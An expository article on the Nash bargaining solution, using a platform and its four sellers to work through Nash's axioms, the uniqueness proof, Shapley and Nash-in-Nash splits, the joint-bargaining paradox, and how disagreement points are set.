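# The Nash bargaining solution as a rule for splitting surplus fairly between a platform and its participants

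## The bargaining problem and Nash's solution

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation among parties who must all consent to the division. It picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, where a party's gain is its payoff under the agreement minus its payoff without one. The American mathematician John Nash published the rule in 1950. Economists use it to model negotiations over prices and wages. It can also serve as a standard of fairness, for instance when a company that runs a marketplace decides how much of the proceeds to keep.

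Take a platform and four sellers who trade on it. Together they earn 100 a month, net of everyone's costs. Apart they earn nothing, because the platform has no goods and the sellers have no other way to reach buyers. The whole 100 is therefore surplus, meaning value that exists only if the parties deal with each other. Some rule has to settle how much the platform keeps and how much goes to the participants' side, which here means the four sellers as one party. (A rule could also treat each seller as a separate party, and the split would then change.)

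### From a negotiation to a diagram

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, represented such situations on a graph, with the platform's payoff on the horizontal axis and the sellers' payoff on the vertical axis. Each point is a pair of payoffs that some agreement can produce, and together these points form the feasible set. In the example, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100). The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that results if the talks fail, here (0, 0). Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, observes that an agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can cause disagreement by refusing.

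The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible payoffs at which neither side can gain without the other losing. For the platform and its sellers, it is the slanted edge of the triangle, where the two payoffs add up to 100. A 50–50 split and a 99–1 split both lie on that edge, so efficiency alone does not determine how to divide the surplus.

The axes measure utility, which need not be money. Nash used the utility scale of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern game theory. It assigns a number to every outcome so that a person prefers higher numbers and values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the numbers it might yield. As with temperature, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so if u describes someone's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a. A party that cares only about its average income can use money as its scale, but for a party that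 dislikes risk, the second 50 adds less utility than the first.

Nash also assumed that the feasible set is closed and bounded, so that a best point exists, and convex, so that every point on a straight line between two feasible points is feasible. Convexity is a mild assumption if the parties can agree to a lottery. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema, so they toss a coin. Nash's assumptions about the bargainers are much stronger: both are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's tastes. A platform usually knows far more about its sellers' business than the sellers know about the platform's.

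### The four axioms

Nash wrote down properties that a reasonable solution should have, which economists call axioms, and proved that only one rule has them all. His article does not model offers or counter-offers. The usual modern statement has four axioms.

| Axiom | Condition | A case that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No other feasible agreement helps one side without hurting the other | The platform and the sellers get 40 each, and 20 goes to waste |
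| Symmetry | If swapping the two sides leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same payoff | The platform gets 60 simply because it is the platform |
| Invariance to rescaling | A change in the units or the zero of one side's utility leaves the agreement as it was | The sellers keep their books in cents, the rule equalises the raw numbers, and the platform ends up with 99.01 and the sellers with 0.99 |
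| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If the feasible set shrinks but still contains the chosen agreement, the choice stays the same | A 50–50 split becomes 37.5–62.5 after a regulator bars the platform from taking more than 60 |

Nash does not number invariance among his assumptions. He builds it in by treating the diagram as fixed only up to changes of scale.

Independence is the most disputed axiom. Nash argued that if two people would settle on a certain point with many options open to them, they should also be willing to promise each other not to look outside a smaller set that contains that point, and the promise should not change the deal. A critic might answer with the regulator's cap in the table, which removes the platform's best possible outcomes but leaves the sellers' unchanged. It is not obvious that the platform should still get as much as before. Kıbrıs prefers the name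 "contraction independence" because the dispute is over whether the lost options are irrelevant. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from a different set of axioms.

Someone who doubts the independence axiom can still derive Nash's rule without it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which treats bargaining among many parties, replaces independence with an axiom called multilateral stability. Suppose two of the four sellers accept their agreed payoffs and leave. If the remaining parties then apply the same rule to what is left, their own payoffs should not change. This condition may be easier to accept than independence when a platform's sellers come and go.

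### The formula, and why no other rule fits

Write p and s for the payoffs of the platform and the sellers, and a and b for their disagreement payoffs. Among all feasible agreements that leave neither side worse off than no deal, Nash's rule selects the one that maximises

(p − a) × (s − b).

This quantity is the Nash product. In the example, a and b are both zero. The product is 2,500 at a 50–50 split, 2,400 at 60–40 and 99 at 99–1.

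The split changes if the frontier is curved. Suppose the sellers dislike risk, so that their utility is the square root of their money, while the platform cares only about average income. The rule then maximises p × √s subject to p + s = 100, which gives the platform about 66.7 and the sellers about 33.3. Kıbrıs does the same calculation for a tariff negotiation and cites a general theorem that a party's Nash payoff rises as its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

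The rule satisfies the axioms. A change that helps one side and does not hurt the other raises the product. Rescaling one side's utility multiplies every product by the same constant, so the ranking of agreements does not change. The best point in a set is also the best in any subset that contains it. And if (x, y) were the best point of a symmetric problem, (y, x) would be equally good, and the point halfway between them would have a higher product than either unless x and y were equal.

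The other half of the theorem, that no other rule satisfies the axioms, takes more care to prove. Take any bargaining problem and any rule that satisfies the axioms, and let N be the feasible point with the highest Nash product.

1. Shift the two utility scales so that the disagreement point sits at (0, 0), and stretch them so that N lands on (1, 1). By invariance, this does not affect which agreement the rule picks. For the platform and its risk-averse sellers, it means dividing the platform's payoff by 66.7 and the sellers' utility by 5.77, the square root of 33.3.

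2. Now no feasible point has coordinates that add up to more than 2. Suppose some point (x, y) did. Because the set is convex, the parties could move a small fraction e of the way from (1, 1) towards it, and the product there would be 1 + e(x + y − 2) + e²(x − 1)(y − 1). When e is small enough, the middle term outweighs the last one, and the product exceeds 1. But 1 was the maximum. So the whole set lies on or below the line on which the coordinates sum to 2, and it touches that line at (1, 1). Mathematicians call this a supporting line. In the example, giving everything to the platform is the point (1.5, 0), giving everything to the sellers is (0, 1.73), and the 50–50 split is (0.75, 1.22). All three sums fall short of 2, the last one narrowly.

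3. Draw the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which encloses the feasible set. (If the set includes payoffs worse than disagreement, extend the triangle down and to the left until it covers them.) The triangle is symmetric, so by symmetry the rule must pick a point with equal coordinates. By Pareto optimality that point must lie on the slanted edge. Only (1, 1) does both.

4. Go back from the triangle to the actual feasible set. This removes only options that the rule had passed over, and (1, 1) is still there. By independence the rule must pick it again. Undo the rescaling, and (1, 1) becomes N.

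Nash used a square where this version uses a triangle, and Osborne's lecture slides, *ECO2030* (2018), use a rectangle. Any symmetric convex shape with an edge along the supporting line will do. The argument uses every axiom, and removing one allows other rules. Dropping symmetry, for example, leaves a family of rules with unequal weights on the two gains.

### When the payoffs are money

The rule becomes very simple under transferable utility, the case in which payoffs are money and the parties can move them from one to the other at no loss. Let V be the total the parties earn together, so that the surplus is V − a − b. If the platform gains g, the sellers gain the rest of the surplus, and the product of the two gains peaks when they are equal. Hence

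p = a + ½(V − a − b) and s = b + ½(V − a − b).

Each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. Suppose that, without each other, the platform could earn 10 from its own brand and the sellers could earn 30 from their own shops. If they earn 100 together, the surplus is 60, so the platform gets 10 + 30 = 40 and the sellers get 30 + 30 = 60.

Rong and Tang (2026), in *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks*, apply this formula to every matched buyer and seller in a market. They note that it coincides with the old practice of splitting the difference, which they trace to Aristotle. Zarchy, Dovrolis and colleagues (2016), in *Nash-Peering*, propose the same formula for disputes between internet networks over who should pay for a direct connection. If the connection saves one network 8 and the other 2, the first pays the second 3, regardless of which sends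 more traffic, and both end up 5 better off.

Nash gave an example of how money changes the solution. Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and value them differently. Without money, the best trade by Nash's rule gives Bill a gain of 12 on his utility scale and Jack a gain of 5 on his. These gains can't be called unequal because the two scales have no common unit. If the same numbers were money values, the trade with the largest total gain would create 18. Jack would give Bill the pen, the toy and the knife, and Bill would give Jack the book and a payment of 9, so each would gain 9.

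However, the equal split of a money surplus is weak evidence for Nash's rule in particular. The economist Walter Trockel points out that the best-known rival solutions all give the same answer when the frontier is a straight line of this type, because Pareto optimality, symmetry and invariance are enough to determine it. The rules differ when the frontier is curved, so any fairness specific to Nash's rule must come from his fourth axiom.

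### In what sense the split is fair

Nash described the solution point as standing for all the agreements that the two parties might accept as "fair bargains". Zarchy and colleagues call the result fair in the sense that the two parties share the surplus equally. In both cases, fairness amounts to what the axioms imply. The only axiom that sounds egalitarian is symmetry, which Nash justified as equality of bargaining skill.

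Nash's rule takes no account of need or desert. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, note that philosophers have justified unequal shares by differences in needs, tastes, beliefs, endowments, effort or contribution, and rights. They then asked people in Israel to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith. Jones gets 100 milligrammes of a vitamin from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith gets 50 from either fruit. If both men get nothing in a disagreement, Nash's rule gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which leaves Jones with twice as much of the vitamin. Only 2% of respondents thought that division the most just. When a different group was told that the same numbers were the prices the two men were willing to pay for fruit they liked, 35% chose it. Nash's rule gives the same division in both cases because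 the payoffs are identical. Kıbrıs notes that critics object to the whole theory because it gives the same solution to any two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point, however much they differ otherwise.

On the platform, this means that effort counts only as a cost. If the sellers do nine-tenths of the work, they are reimbursed for it before the surplus is measured, and they still get half of what remains. Need can even reduce a party's share. Sellers who live from month to month are likely to be more risk-averse than a large company, and under the square-root assumption above, this cuts their share from 50 to 33.

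### Standard or forecast

Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways to read a bargaining rule. It can be a forecast of what bargainers will agree on, judged by how well it describes real negotiations, or a prescription, like an arbitrator's decision, judged by whether people would want to live by it. Nash's own position is less clear than later writers suggest. Kıbrıs attributes the forecasting view to him, whereas Yaari and Bar-Hillel write that he claimed moral force for the method. Nash's article gives some support to both readings, since he wanted to determine what each person "should expect to get" and assumed perfectly rational people.

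Models of negotiation support the forecast. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash derived his solution a second time, from a model of how the two sides negotiate. Osborne presents a later model in which two people take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small chance that the talks collapse. Each proposer offers just enough that the other person gains nothing by refusing. If they are dividing 100, both get nothing after a collapse, and the chance of collapse is 10%, the person who makes the first offer gets 52.6. If the chance is 1%, that person gets 50.25. As the chance shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, even when the frontier of possible agreements is curved.

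Peitler (2024) reports in *Rational Bargaining* that applied economists commonly assume Nash's solution when they study wage talks or the prices that hospitals and insurers negotiate, and results like these help explain why. They have little bearing on a platform that announces its commission and lets sellers take it or leave it, because that relationship has no alternating offers and the model gives no reason to expect the platform to offer half the surplus. So for a platform the rule is mainly of interest as a standard. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (2026) uses it this way for auctions, with the product of the seller's revenue and the buyers' total surplus as a criterion of fairness between the two sides.

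Peitler objects to Nash's rule as a standard. Suppose an arbitrator must award one indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's rule prescribes a coin flip and ranks it strictly above giving the item to either person. But an arbitrator whose own preferences follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms values the flip at the average of the two awards, so they cannot prefer it to both. Many people will still think the coin flip fair because it gives each person a chance. Peitler replies that this appeal comes from things outside the problem, such as the pleasure of being treated equally in public or protection against a biased arbitrator.

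The objection would matter to a platform with a single top search position and two sellers who want it. It has less force for a sum of money, which the parties can divide without a lottery. Peitler prefers to rescale each side's utility so that disagreement counts as 0 and its best outcome as 1, and then maximise the sum. For the platform's 100, that sum is 1 for every possible split, including 99–1.

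## Deciding whether participants bargain as one party or many

The 50–50 split of the platform's 100 depended on counting the four sellers as one party. If each seller counts separately, Nash's rule leaves the platform with 20, and other bargaining arrangements leave it with 68 or 90. No earlier assumption changed the split as much. Risk aversion among the sellers raised the platform's share from 50 to 67, and giving both sides an income of their own lowered it to 40.

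Comparing the arrangements requires knowing what smaller groups can earn. Suppose the sellers are interchangeable and the platform earns nothing with no sellers, 60 a month with one, 85 with two, 95 with three and, as before, 100 with all four. Each seller adds less than the one before (60, 25, 10, then 5) because their goods partly compete for the same customers.

### Four splits of the same 100

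If a platform and four sellers must all consent to a split of 100, the per-participant Nash solution maximises the product of their five gains. That product is largest when the gains are equal, because moving a little money from a larger gain to a smaller one always raises it. Each party therefore gets 20, including the platform. The solution ignores what smaller groups could earn because it assumes that a single refusal leaves everyone with nothing. That assumption is odd here, since the platform and any three sellers could earn 95 without the fourth, yet the split gives those four parties only 80 in total. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) treats this kind of threat as a constraint on the solution, not as a disagreement payoff.

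If the sellers form an association that signs for all of them or for none, only two parties bargain. Either can still destroy the whole surplus by refusing, so each gets 50, which is 12.5 per seller.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, pays each party the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time in random order. With five parties, the platform is equally likely to join in any of the five positions. When it joins, it adds everything it can earn with the sellers already there, which is 0, 60, 85, 95 or 100. The average is 340 ÷ 5 = 68, and the sellers share the other 32.

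Finally, the platform could bargain with each seller separately, with each pair assuming that the other three deals will stand. If one seller walks away, the total drops from 100 to 95, so each negotiation is over 5. The pair splits this equally, so each seller gets 2.5 and the platform keeps 100 − 4 × 2.5 = 90. Economists call this arrangement Nash-in-Nash because each pair's Nash bargain is part of a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee (2014), in *“Nash-in-Nash” Bargaining*, trace it to work by Horn and Wolinsky in 1988 and report that US regulators used a similar model to assess the merger of Comcast and NBC.

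| How the sellers bargain | What one seller's refusal does | Platform | Sellers together | Each seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As four of five equal parties | Destroys all 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| As one bloc | Destroys all 100, because they refuse together | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Separately, Shapley value | Costs 5 and reopens the other deals | 68 | 32 | 8 |
| Separately, Nash-in-Nash | Costs 5 and leaves the other deals alone | 90 | 10 | 2.5 |

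The third row describes the Shapley value as a result of negotiation, although the definition mentions only the orders in which parties join. Yu and Waehrer (2024) connect the two in *Recursive Nash-in-Nash bargaining solution*. In their version of Nash-in-Nash bargaining, the parties to a failed negotiation expect everyone who remains to bargain again, knowing about the failure, instead of assuming that the other deals stay the same. Under some assumptions, this gives the Shapley value.

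We can solve the example by starting with one seller and adding the others one at a time. The platform and a single seller split 60 equally, so the platform gets 30. With two sellers, the platform would still get 30 if it lost one. If each seller gains s, the platform gets 30 + s, and the total is 30 + 3s = 85, so s is 18.3 and the platform gets 48.3. With three sellers, the platform would get 48.3 if it lost one, and the same calculation gives it 60. With four, 60 + 5s = 100, so each seller gets 8 and the platform gets 68.

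The gap between 68 and 90 comes entirely from what people expect to happen after a negotiation breaks down. When one seller leaves, each of the remaining three becomes worth 10 to the platform instead of 5. Under Nash-in-Nash, they never use that advantage. This may be realistic while they have fixed contracts with the platform, but it is much less so once those contracts come up for renewal.

In *Modeling Bargaining Competition*, Froeb, Mares and Tschantz (2019) raise the related objection that under Nash-in-Nash, a firm in several negotiations behaves as if it were bargaining against itself. Earlier justifications of Nash-in-Nash assumed that the firm sent a separate agent to each negotiation and that these agents could not communicate. Collard-Wexler and colleagues answer part of this criticism with a model in which one firm makes and answers several offers at once and can use what it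 learns in one negotiation in another. Prices still approach Nash-in-Nash as the time between offers shrinks, provided that the sellers are substitutes or only weak complements.

Economists long cited Stole and Zwiebel's model of wage bargaining as game-theoretic support for the Shapley value. In *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio showed that the model does not produce Shapley values. They proposed a different sequence of offers, the Rolodex game, which does.

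### The joint-bargaining paradox

The association improves the sellers' position if they would otherwise get 10 or 32, and worsens it if they would otherwise get 80. The second possibility surprises most people, who expect bargaining together to help. The economist John Harsanyi pointed it out in a 1977 book, and it is now called the Harsanyi paradox or the joint-bargaining paradox.

In pure bargaining, where no group smaller than the whole can earn anything extra, participants can lose by merging into one party. Suppose a platform needs all four of its sellers to operate, and together they create a surplus of 100. Five equal parties would get 20 each. If two sellers merge, there are four parties with 25 each, so each merged seller gets 12.5, while the platform and the two other sellers each gain 5. If three merge, each of them gets 11.1. If all four merge, each gets 12.5 and the platform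 gets 50. In general, when two of n equal parties merge, each member's share falls from 1/n to 1/(2(n − 1)), which is smaller whenever n is more than two.

Chae and Heidhues (2004), in *A group bargaining solution*, built a solution with this property. It applies Nash's rule across the groups and again within each of them. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, write it as one formula: maximise the product of everyone's gains after raising each gain to the power 1/c, where c is the number of people in that person's group. For the platform and a bloc of four sellers, this is

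g × h₁^¼ × h₂^¼ × h₃^¼ × h₄^¼,

where g is the platform's gain and the h's are the sellers' gains. If the sellers are alike and each gains h, the four factors multiply to h, and the expression is the ordinary Nash product for the platform and one seller. One of Chae and Heidhues's axioms requires exactly that: a group of identical people should do as well as a single member bargaining on its behalf. When the parties divide a sum of money, every group gets the same amount, and a member of a group of c people among p groups gets 1/(p × c) of the total. For a seller, that is 1/(2 × 4), or 12.5.

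The formula depends little on which theory one starts from. Bergantiños and colleagues proved that five earlier solutions for more general games with groups, most of them extensions of the Owen value, all reduce to it in pure bargaining. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, works like the Shapley value except that the members of a group always join one directly after another. With all four sellers in one group, the platform joins either first, adding 0, or last, adding 100, so it gets the average, 50. If the sellers form two pairs, the platform adds 0, 85 or 100 and gets 61.7.

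In *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga (2005) reports Chae and Heidhues's explanation of why merging hurts, which is that people who merge give up their separate "rights to talk" for a single one, and this strengthens the outsiders. Vidal-Puga defines the right to talk as the right to make a proposal, and then asks what happens if members of the merged group keep that right.

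His model runs in rounds. In each group, a randomly chosen member proposes a division of the whole sum, and the other members vote on it. If anyone objects, either the round starts again or, with some fixed probability, the proposer drops out of the talks. Once every group has a proposal, one is drawn at random and the other groups vote on it. An objection at this stage either restarts the round or eliminates the whole proposing group. In an earlier version, each group had the same chance of selection, and the result was the Owen value. In the new version, a group's chance is proportional to its size, so a bloc of four sellers is four times as likely as the platform to have its proposal drawn. The model gives the sellers 80 and the platform 20 when applied to the platform and its association.

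Vidal-Puga tests the idea on a three-player example from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis (2003). Alone, players 1 and 2 can each earn 1 and player 3 can earn 2.6875. Player 3 can earn 3.875 together with either of the others, and all three together can earn 5.1875. Players 1 and 2 can earn 2.5 as a pair if they know everything about each other, but only 2 if each has private information that the other cannot check.

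| What players 1 and 2 each get | Pair can earn 2.5 | Pair can earn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining separately (Shapley value) | 1.219 | 1.135 |
| United, every group equally likely to propose (Owen value) | 1.250 | 1.125 |
| United, chance to propose grows with size | 1.250 | 1.167 |

The paradox appears in the middle of the right-hand column, where the two players in the pair each lose a hundredth by uniting. The pair brings 2 and player 3 brings 2.6875, so their agreement creates a surplus of 0.5. The pair gets half of that surplus under the Owen value and two-thirds under Vidal-Puga's rule. In the left-hand column, the pair and player 3 already earn 5.1875 without each other, so there is no surplus to divide and the two rules agree.

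The later, published version, Vidal-Puga (2012), shows that the outcome is a Shapley value weighted by group size, and that the paradox does not occur in convex games, where a party adds more when more others have already joined. Each additional seller on the platform adds less than the one before, so this guarantee does not cover the sellers, though they do gain in this instance.

Suppose two people divide 1 equally, and one of them brings along a third person who contributes nothing. Under Vidal-Puga's rule, which lets a group's size affect its share, the pair now gets two-thirds: 7/12 for the original bargainer and 1/12 for the companion. He defends this by comparing the bargainer to someone who says they must check with their spouse, which forces the other side to convince two people. That may be fair for a married couple, but on a platform the rule would reward sellers for signing up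 people who contribute nothing.

In *Bargaining among groups*, Chae and Moulin (2010) use a consistency axiom and some invariance and monotonicity conditions to derive a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to an exponent α. Their axioms do not determine α, so they leave open how much size matters. If α = 0, size is irrelevant and the platform gets 50 against its four sellers. If α = 1, it gets 20. If α = ½, the bloc of sellers has twice the platform's bargaining power and the platform gets 33.3.

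Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* instead traces the paradox to the assumption that members act through one representative. A group that can sign any contract has no reason to restrict itself this way. In earlier work, Imai and Watanabe found that if members agree only on how to pool and share their takings, and still bargain as individuals, a sum of money is divided the same way with or without the group. This holds for people who care only about average income.

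When members are risk-averse, a contract can even make a group stronger. In Imai's example, three people divide a total of 1. One has utility equal to money, and the other two have utility equal to its square root. Nash's rule gives them ½, ¼ and ¼. If the two risk-averse people appoint one of themselves to speak for both, their joint share falls from ½ to ⅓. If they instead sign a contract under which one member's pay rises with the square of what the pair brings in, the square cancels the square root, and that member bargains like a risk-neutral person. Both members also keep their chance to propose, so the pair's share rises from ½ to ⅔. The two need not share the gain equally.

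### When uniting pays

If the platform can do without any one seller, sellers gain by merging instead. Under Nash-in-Nash, a seller alone can threaten the platform with a loss of 5. Two sellers who merge can threaten it with a loss of 100 − 85 = 15, and together they get 7.5 instead of 5. Three can threaten a loss of 40 and get 20 instead of 7.5, and all four get 50 instead of 10. They gain because the loss from removing several sellers together exceeds the sum of the losses from removing them one at a time. Collard-Wexler and colleagues mention hospitals as an example. An insurer can replace one hospital in a town with another, but it cannot easily replace both, so hospital mergers can raise the prices that insurers pay.

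The same inequality is their condition for Nash-in-Nash to make sense. In their example, a car maker needs parts from three suppliers and earns 1 if it has all three and 0 otherwise. Each supplier's deal is worth 1 to the car maker once the other two are in place, so each supplier would get ½ under Nash-in-Nash. The car maker would pay 1.5 in total for something worth 1, so it would rather not sign. Suppliers like these are in a pure bargaining situation. An equal split among all four parties would give the suppliers 0.75 in total, and merging into one party would cut that to 0.5.

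*The value of being indispensable* (Stancsics, 2022) studies one indispensable party, such as a platform, facing many small, identical ones. If a fraction t of the small parties can produce t^α of the total with the platform's help, the platform's Shapley value is the average of t^α over all fractions, or 1/(1 + α) of the total. When α is ½, early joiners produce most of the value, the small parties are substitutes, and the platform gets two-thirds. When α is 2, the small parties need one another, and the platform gets a third. An association would get them half in either case, so they gain by uniting if α is below 1 and lose if it is above 1. The small parties also keep a positive share however many there are, whereas the per-participant Nash solution would drive the platform's share towards zero.

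The choice between the Shapley value and Nash-in-Nash affects how harmful a merger looks. In the example, the association multiplies the sellers' income by five if they previously had 10, and by about one and a half if they previously had 32. Froeb and colleagues make the general point that Nash-in-Nash makes the market look more competitive before a merger, and the merger more harmful, than the Shapley value does.

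Merging can also help participants when nobody is replaceable, because of their attitudes to risk. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, consider two towns, each with one cable operator and one broadcaster. A 1992 American law had allowed broadcasters to demand payment from the cable companies that carried their signals. The two operators don't compete, and neither could replace the other. If they merge, the merged operator has less to fear from each negotiation, because a breakdown in one town still leaves it the income from the other. Chae and Heidhues call this the fall-back position effect. They add a risk-sharing effect, by which two owners who split a possible loss may be willing to risk more than one owner who bears it alone.

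Suppose each town's surplus is 100 and everyone's utility is the square root of their money. If the operators bargain separately, each gets 50. Chae and Heidhues's method measures how much each side would give up to avoid a small chance of breakdown, adds the amounts for the two merged operators, and finds the split at which the two sides are equally willing to concede. The merged operators then get about 63 in each town. If everyone cared only about average income, they would still get 50, and the conditions behind Chae and Heidhues's result exclude such people. So this argument may help small sellers who fear a bad month, but it would do little for large firms.

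In many markets, sellers are not allowed to bargain as one party. Collard-Wexler and colleagues note that agreements between firms on the same side can count as collusion under antitrust law. Four sellers who negotiate their commission together may therefore be breaking the law. But a platform that adopts the 50–50 split as its own standard gives them the share an association would have won.

### Counting heads as a choice of weight

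For money, the per-participant solution turns out to be a two-sided solution in disguise. Let the surplus be S, let the platform gain g, and let n participants gain h₁ to hₙ. Write H for the participants' total, so that g + H = S. The per-participant rule maximises

g × h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ.

Fix H for the moment. The product of n numbers with a given sum is largest when they are equal, so each participant gains H/n, and the expression becomes g × (H/n)ⁿ. The factor 1/nⁿ is a constant and does not affect where the maximum lies. That leaves g × Hⁿ. Taking the (n + 1)th root does not move the maximum either, and it gives

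g^(1/(n+1)) × H^(n/(n+1)).

This is the two-party Nash product with bargaining weights (the exponents on the gains) of 1/(n + 1) for the platform and n/(n + 1) for the participants' side. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 1/g = n/(S − g), so the platform's gain is g = S/(n + 1). The platform gets a fifth of the surplus with four sellers, a tenth with nine, and a thousandth with 999.

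The proof allows participants to contribute different amounts and have different disagreement payoffs, but it requires that money can move freely among them. In an auction, where most bidders leave with nothing and the rules limit who can pay whom, the step that replaces the individual gains with their total fails, and the two solutions can differ.

The per-participant rule gives the participants' side a weight of n/(n + 1) by treating the company as one person and the other side as many. Counting people doesn't justify that weight, because the company is also a group. If it has four owners and each of them counts, eight people get 12.5 each, and the owners together have 50 again. Participants can also manipulate the rule, since four sellers who open two accounts each would cut the platform's share from 20 to 11.1. Extra accounts don't change the split under the two-sided rule, which gives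 the participants' side half however many accounts are on it.

Counting each participant as a separate party with equal weight is easier to defend when every participant can stop the project, as when a product needs a licence from each of several patent holders. No single seller can do this on a platform where sellers are interchangeable, but the rule treats each one as if they could.

### A platform between buyers and sellers

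So far the platform and its sellers have divided what buyers paid, and the buyers have not taken part in the bargain. If the platform only matches buyers with sellers, and the surplus includes what the buyers gain from their purchases, the bargain has three sides. If all three are needed to create any value, the solution of Chae and Heidhues gives each side a third. With a surplus of 100, four sellers and six buyers, the platform gets 33.3, each seller 8.3 and each buyer 5.6. If all eleven bargained as separate parties, the platform would get only 9.1.

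Treating buyers and sellers as one party brings back the paradox. Their joint share falls from 66.7 to 50, and the platform gains 16.7 without doing anything. A platform that describes its rule as an equal split between itself and "its users" has chosen the way of counting parties that gives it the larger share.

The Shapley value also happens to give the platform a third when both sides are large and the value created is proportional to the number of buyers times the number of sellers, as it would be if every possible pair had the same small chance of trading. If a fraction t of each side has joined before the platform, they can create t² of the total with its help, so the third follows from Stancsics's formula with α = 2. The platform gets more if sellers partly duplicate one another, as in the example.

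Stancsics also finds that with bargaining, each side's fee depends on the surplus that arises on that side. In the standard model, where the platform sets its prices, the fee depends on how readily people join and how much their presence is worth to the other side. A platform that moves from setting prices to sharing surplus would therefore have to measure buyers' and sellers' gains separately, even if it then treats them as one party.

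## Establishing what each side gets without a deal

When the parties divide money by Nash's rule, a side that could earn 10 more without a deal gets 5 more from the deal, and the other side gets 5 less. Most of the examples so far assumed disagreement payoffs of zero. For a real platform, someone has to estimate these payoffs and decide how the estimates enter the rule, because economists disagree about whether money a party could earn elsewhere belongs in the disagreement point.

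### Who leaves, and what happens next

The platform's disagreement payoff is what it would earn with no participants, such as income from its own brand or the value of an unsold item it keeps, minus any costs it would still have to pay. Suppose the platform pays 10 a month for servers whether or not anyone trades. Its disagreement payoff is then −10, the parties share a gain of 110, and the platform ends up with −10 + 55 = 45 instead of 50. If it could cancel the servers as soon as the talks failed, it would get 50. The split therefore depends on how far ahead one looks, since a cost that is fixed this month may be avoidable next year.

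Without the platform, a seller might use a rival platform, sell directly to customers, or earn nothing. A buyer's alternative is often the price elsewhere, such as what a driver would pay at a different charging station.

The payoffs without a deal depend on who leaves. In the running example, the platform earns 95 if one of its four sellers leaves and nothing if they all do. If the four bargain as a bloc, the platform's payoff without a deal is therefore zero. An analyst who used 95 instead, reasoning that the platform can always do without one seller, would give the platform 97.5 and the four sellers together 2.5, which is what a single seller gets under Nash-in-Nash.

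The sellers' figure raises the same difficulty. Suppose a single seller who moved to a rival platform would earn 5, because the rival has few buyers, but all four moving together would bring their customers and earn 60 in total. Adding up four separate departures gives 20, so the sellers get 60 of the 100 under the formula, whereas using the joint departure gives them 80. Adding up separate departures can also overstate the sellers' figure, for instance if the rival has room for only one more seller.

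What a participant gets by leaving also depends on what the others do next. Vohra and Ray consider three identical firms that could form a cartel. In convenient units, the three earn 144 together, or 48 each. If one firm left and the other two stayed together, the leaver would earn 64 and the pair would share 64, or 32 each. But each firm in the pair could get 36 if all three competed separately, so the pair would split up. The leaver would then also get 36, so no firm gains by leaving. When the firms' costs differ, the remaining pair may stay together, which makes the threat to leave worth more.

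### Subtracting the option or using it as a floor

Suppose the sellers together could earn 30 on a rival platform, while the original platform would get nothing without them. One method uses the 30 as the sellers' disagreement point, so they get 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65. Another starts from the 50–50 deal the two sides would make if the rival did not exist, and raises the sellers' share only if they would otherwise leave. They would not leave for 30, so they still get 50. If the rival offered 60, the platform would have to match it but would have no reason to pay more.

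| What the sellers could earn elsewhere | Sellers' share if the rule subtracts it | Sellers' share if it is a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 |

Economists call the split "split-the-difference" when it subtracts each side's outside option before dividing the surplus, and "deal-me-out" when the outside option only sets a minimum for what that side gets. Vohra and Ray note that some studies of bargaining between firms use the first method, while others, including one by Collard-Wexler and colleagues, use the second.

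The argument for treating an outside option as a floor is that a threat to leave has to be credible. Suppose the platform and its sellers alternate offers over how to split 100, and either side can leave for good after refusing an offer. If the sellers could get 30 elsewhere, they would refuse a low offer and make a counter-offer, because they expect about 50 from continuing to bargain. The platform can work this out, so the outside option does not raise its offer. If the sellers could get 60 elsewhere, they would leave rather than accept less. The platform prefers 40 to nothing, so it offers exactly 60. If each side could get more than 50 elsewhere, there is no deal to make.

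Talks can also fail without anyone choosing to leave. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a model in which delay makes a deal worth less with one in which each refusal risks a breakdown. Both lead to Nash's solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible, but they need different disagreement points. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) distinguishes three ways for talks to fail: a side walks out, an outside event ends them, or they go on forever. It argues that the disagreement point should be what the parties get while deadlocked, including the chance that an outside event ends the talks, and that what a side gets by walking out only sets a minimum for its share of a deal.

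This can be made exact. Let outside events end the talks at rate λ, and let both sides discount the future at rate ρ. If a breakdown gives a side b, its disagreement payoff is

b × λ / (λ + ρ).

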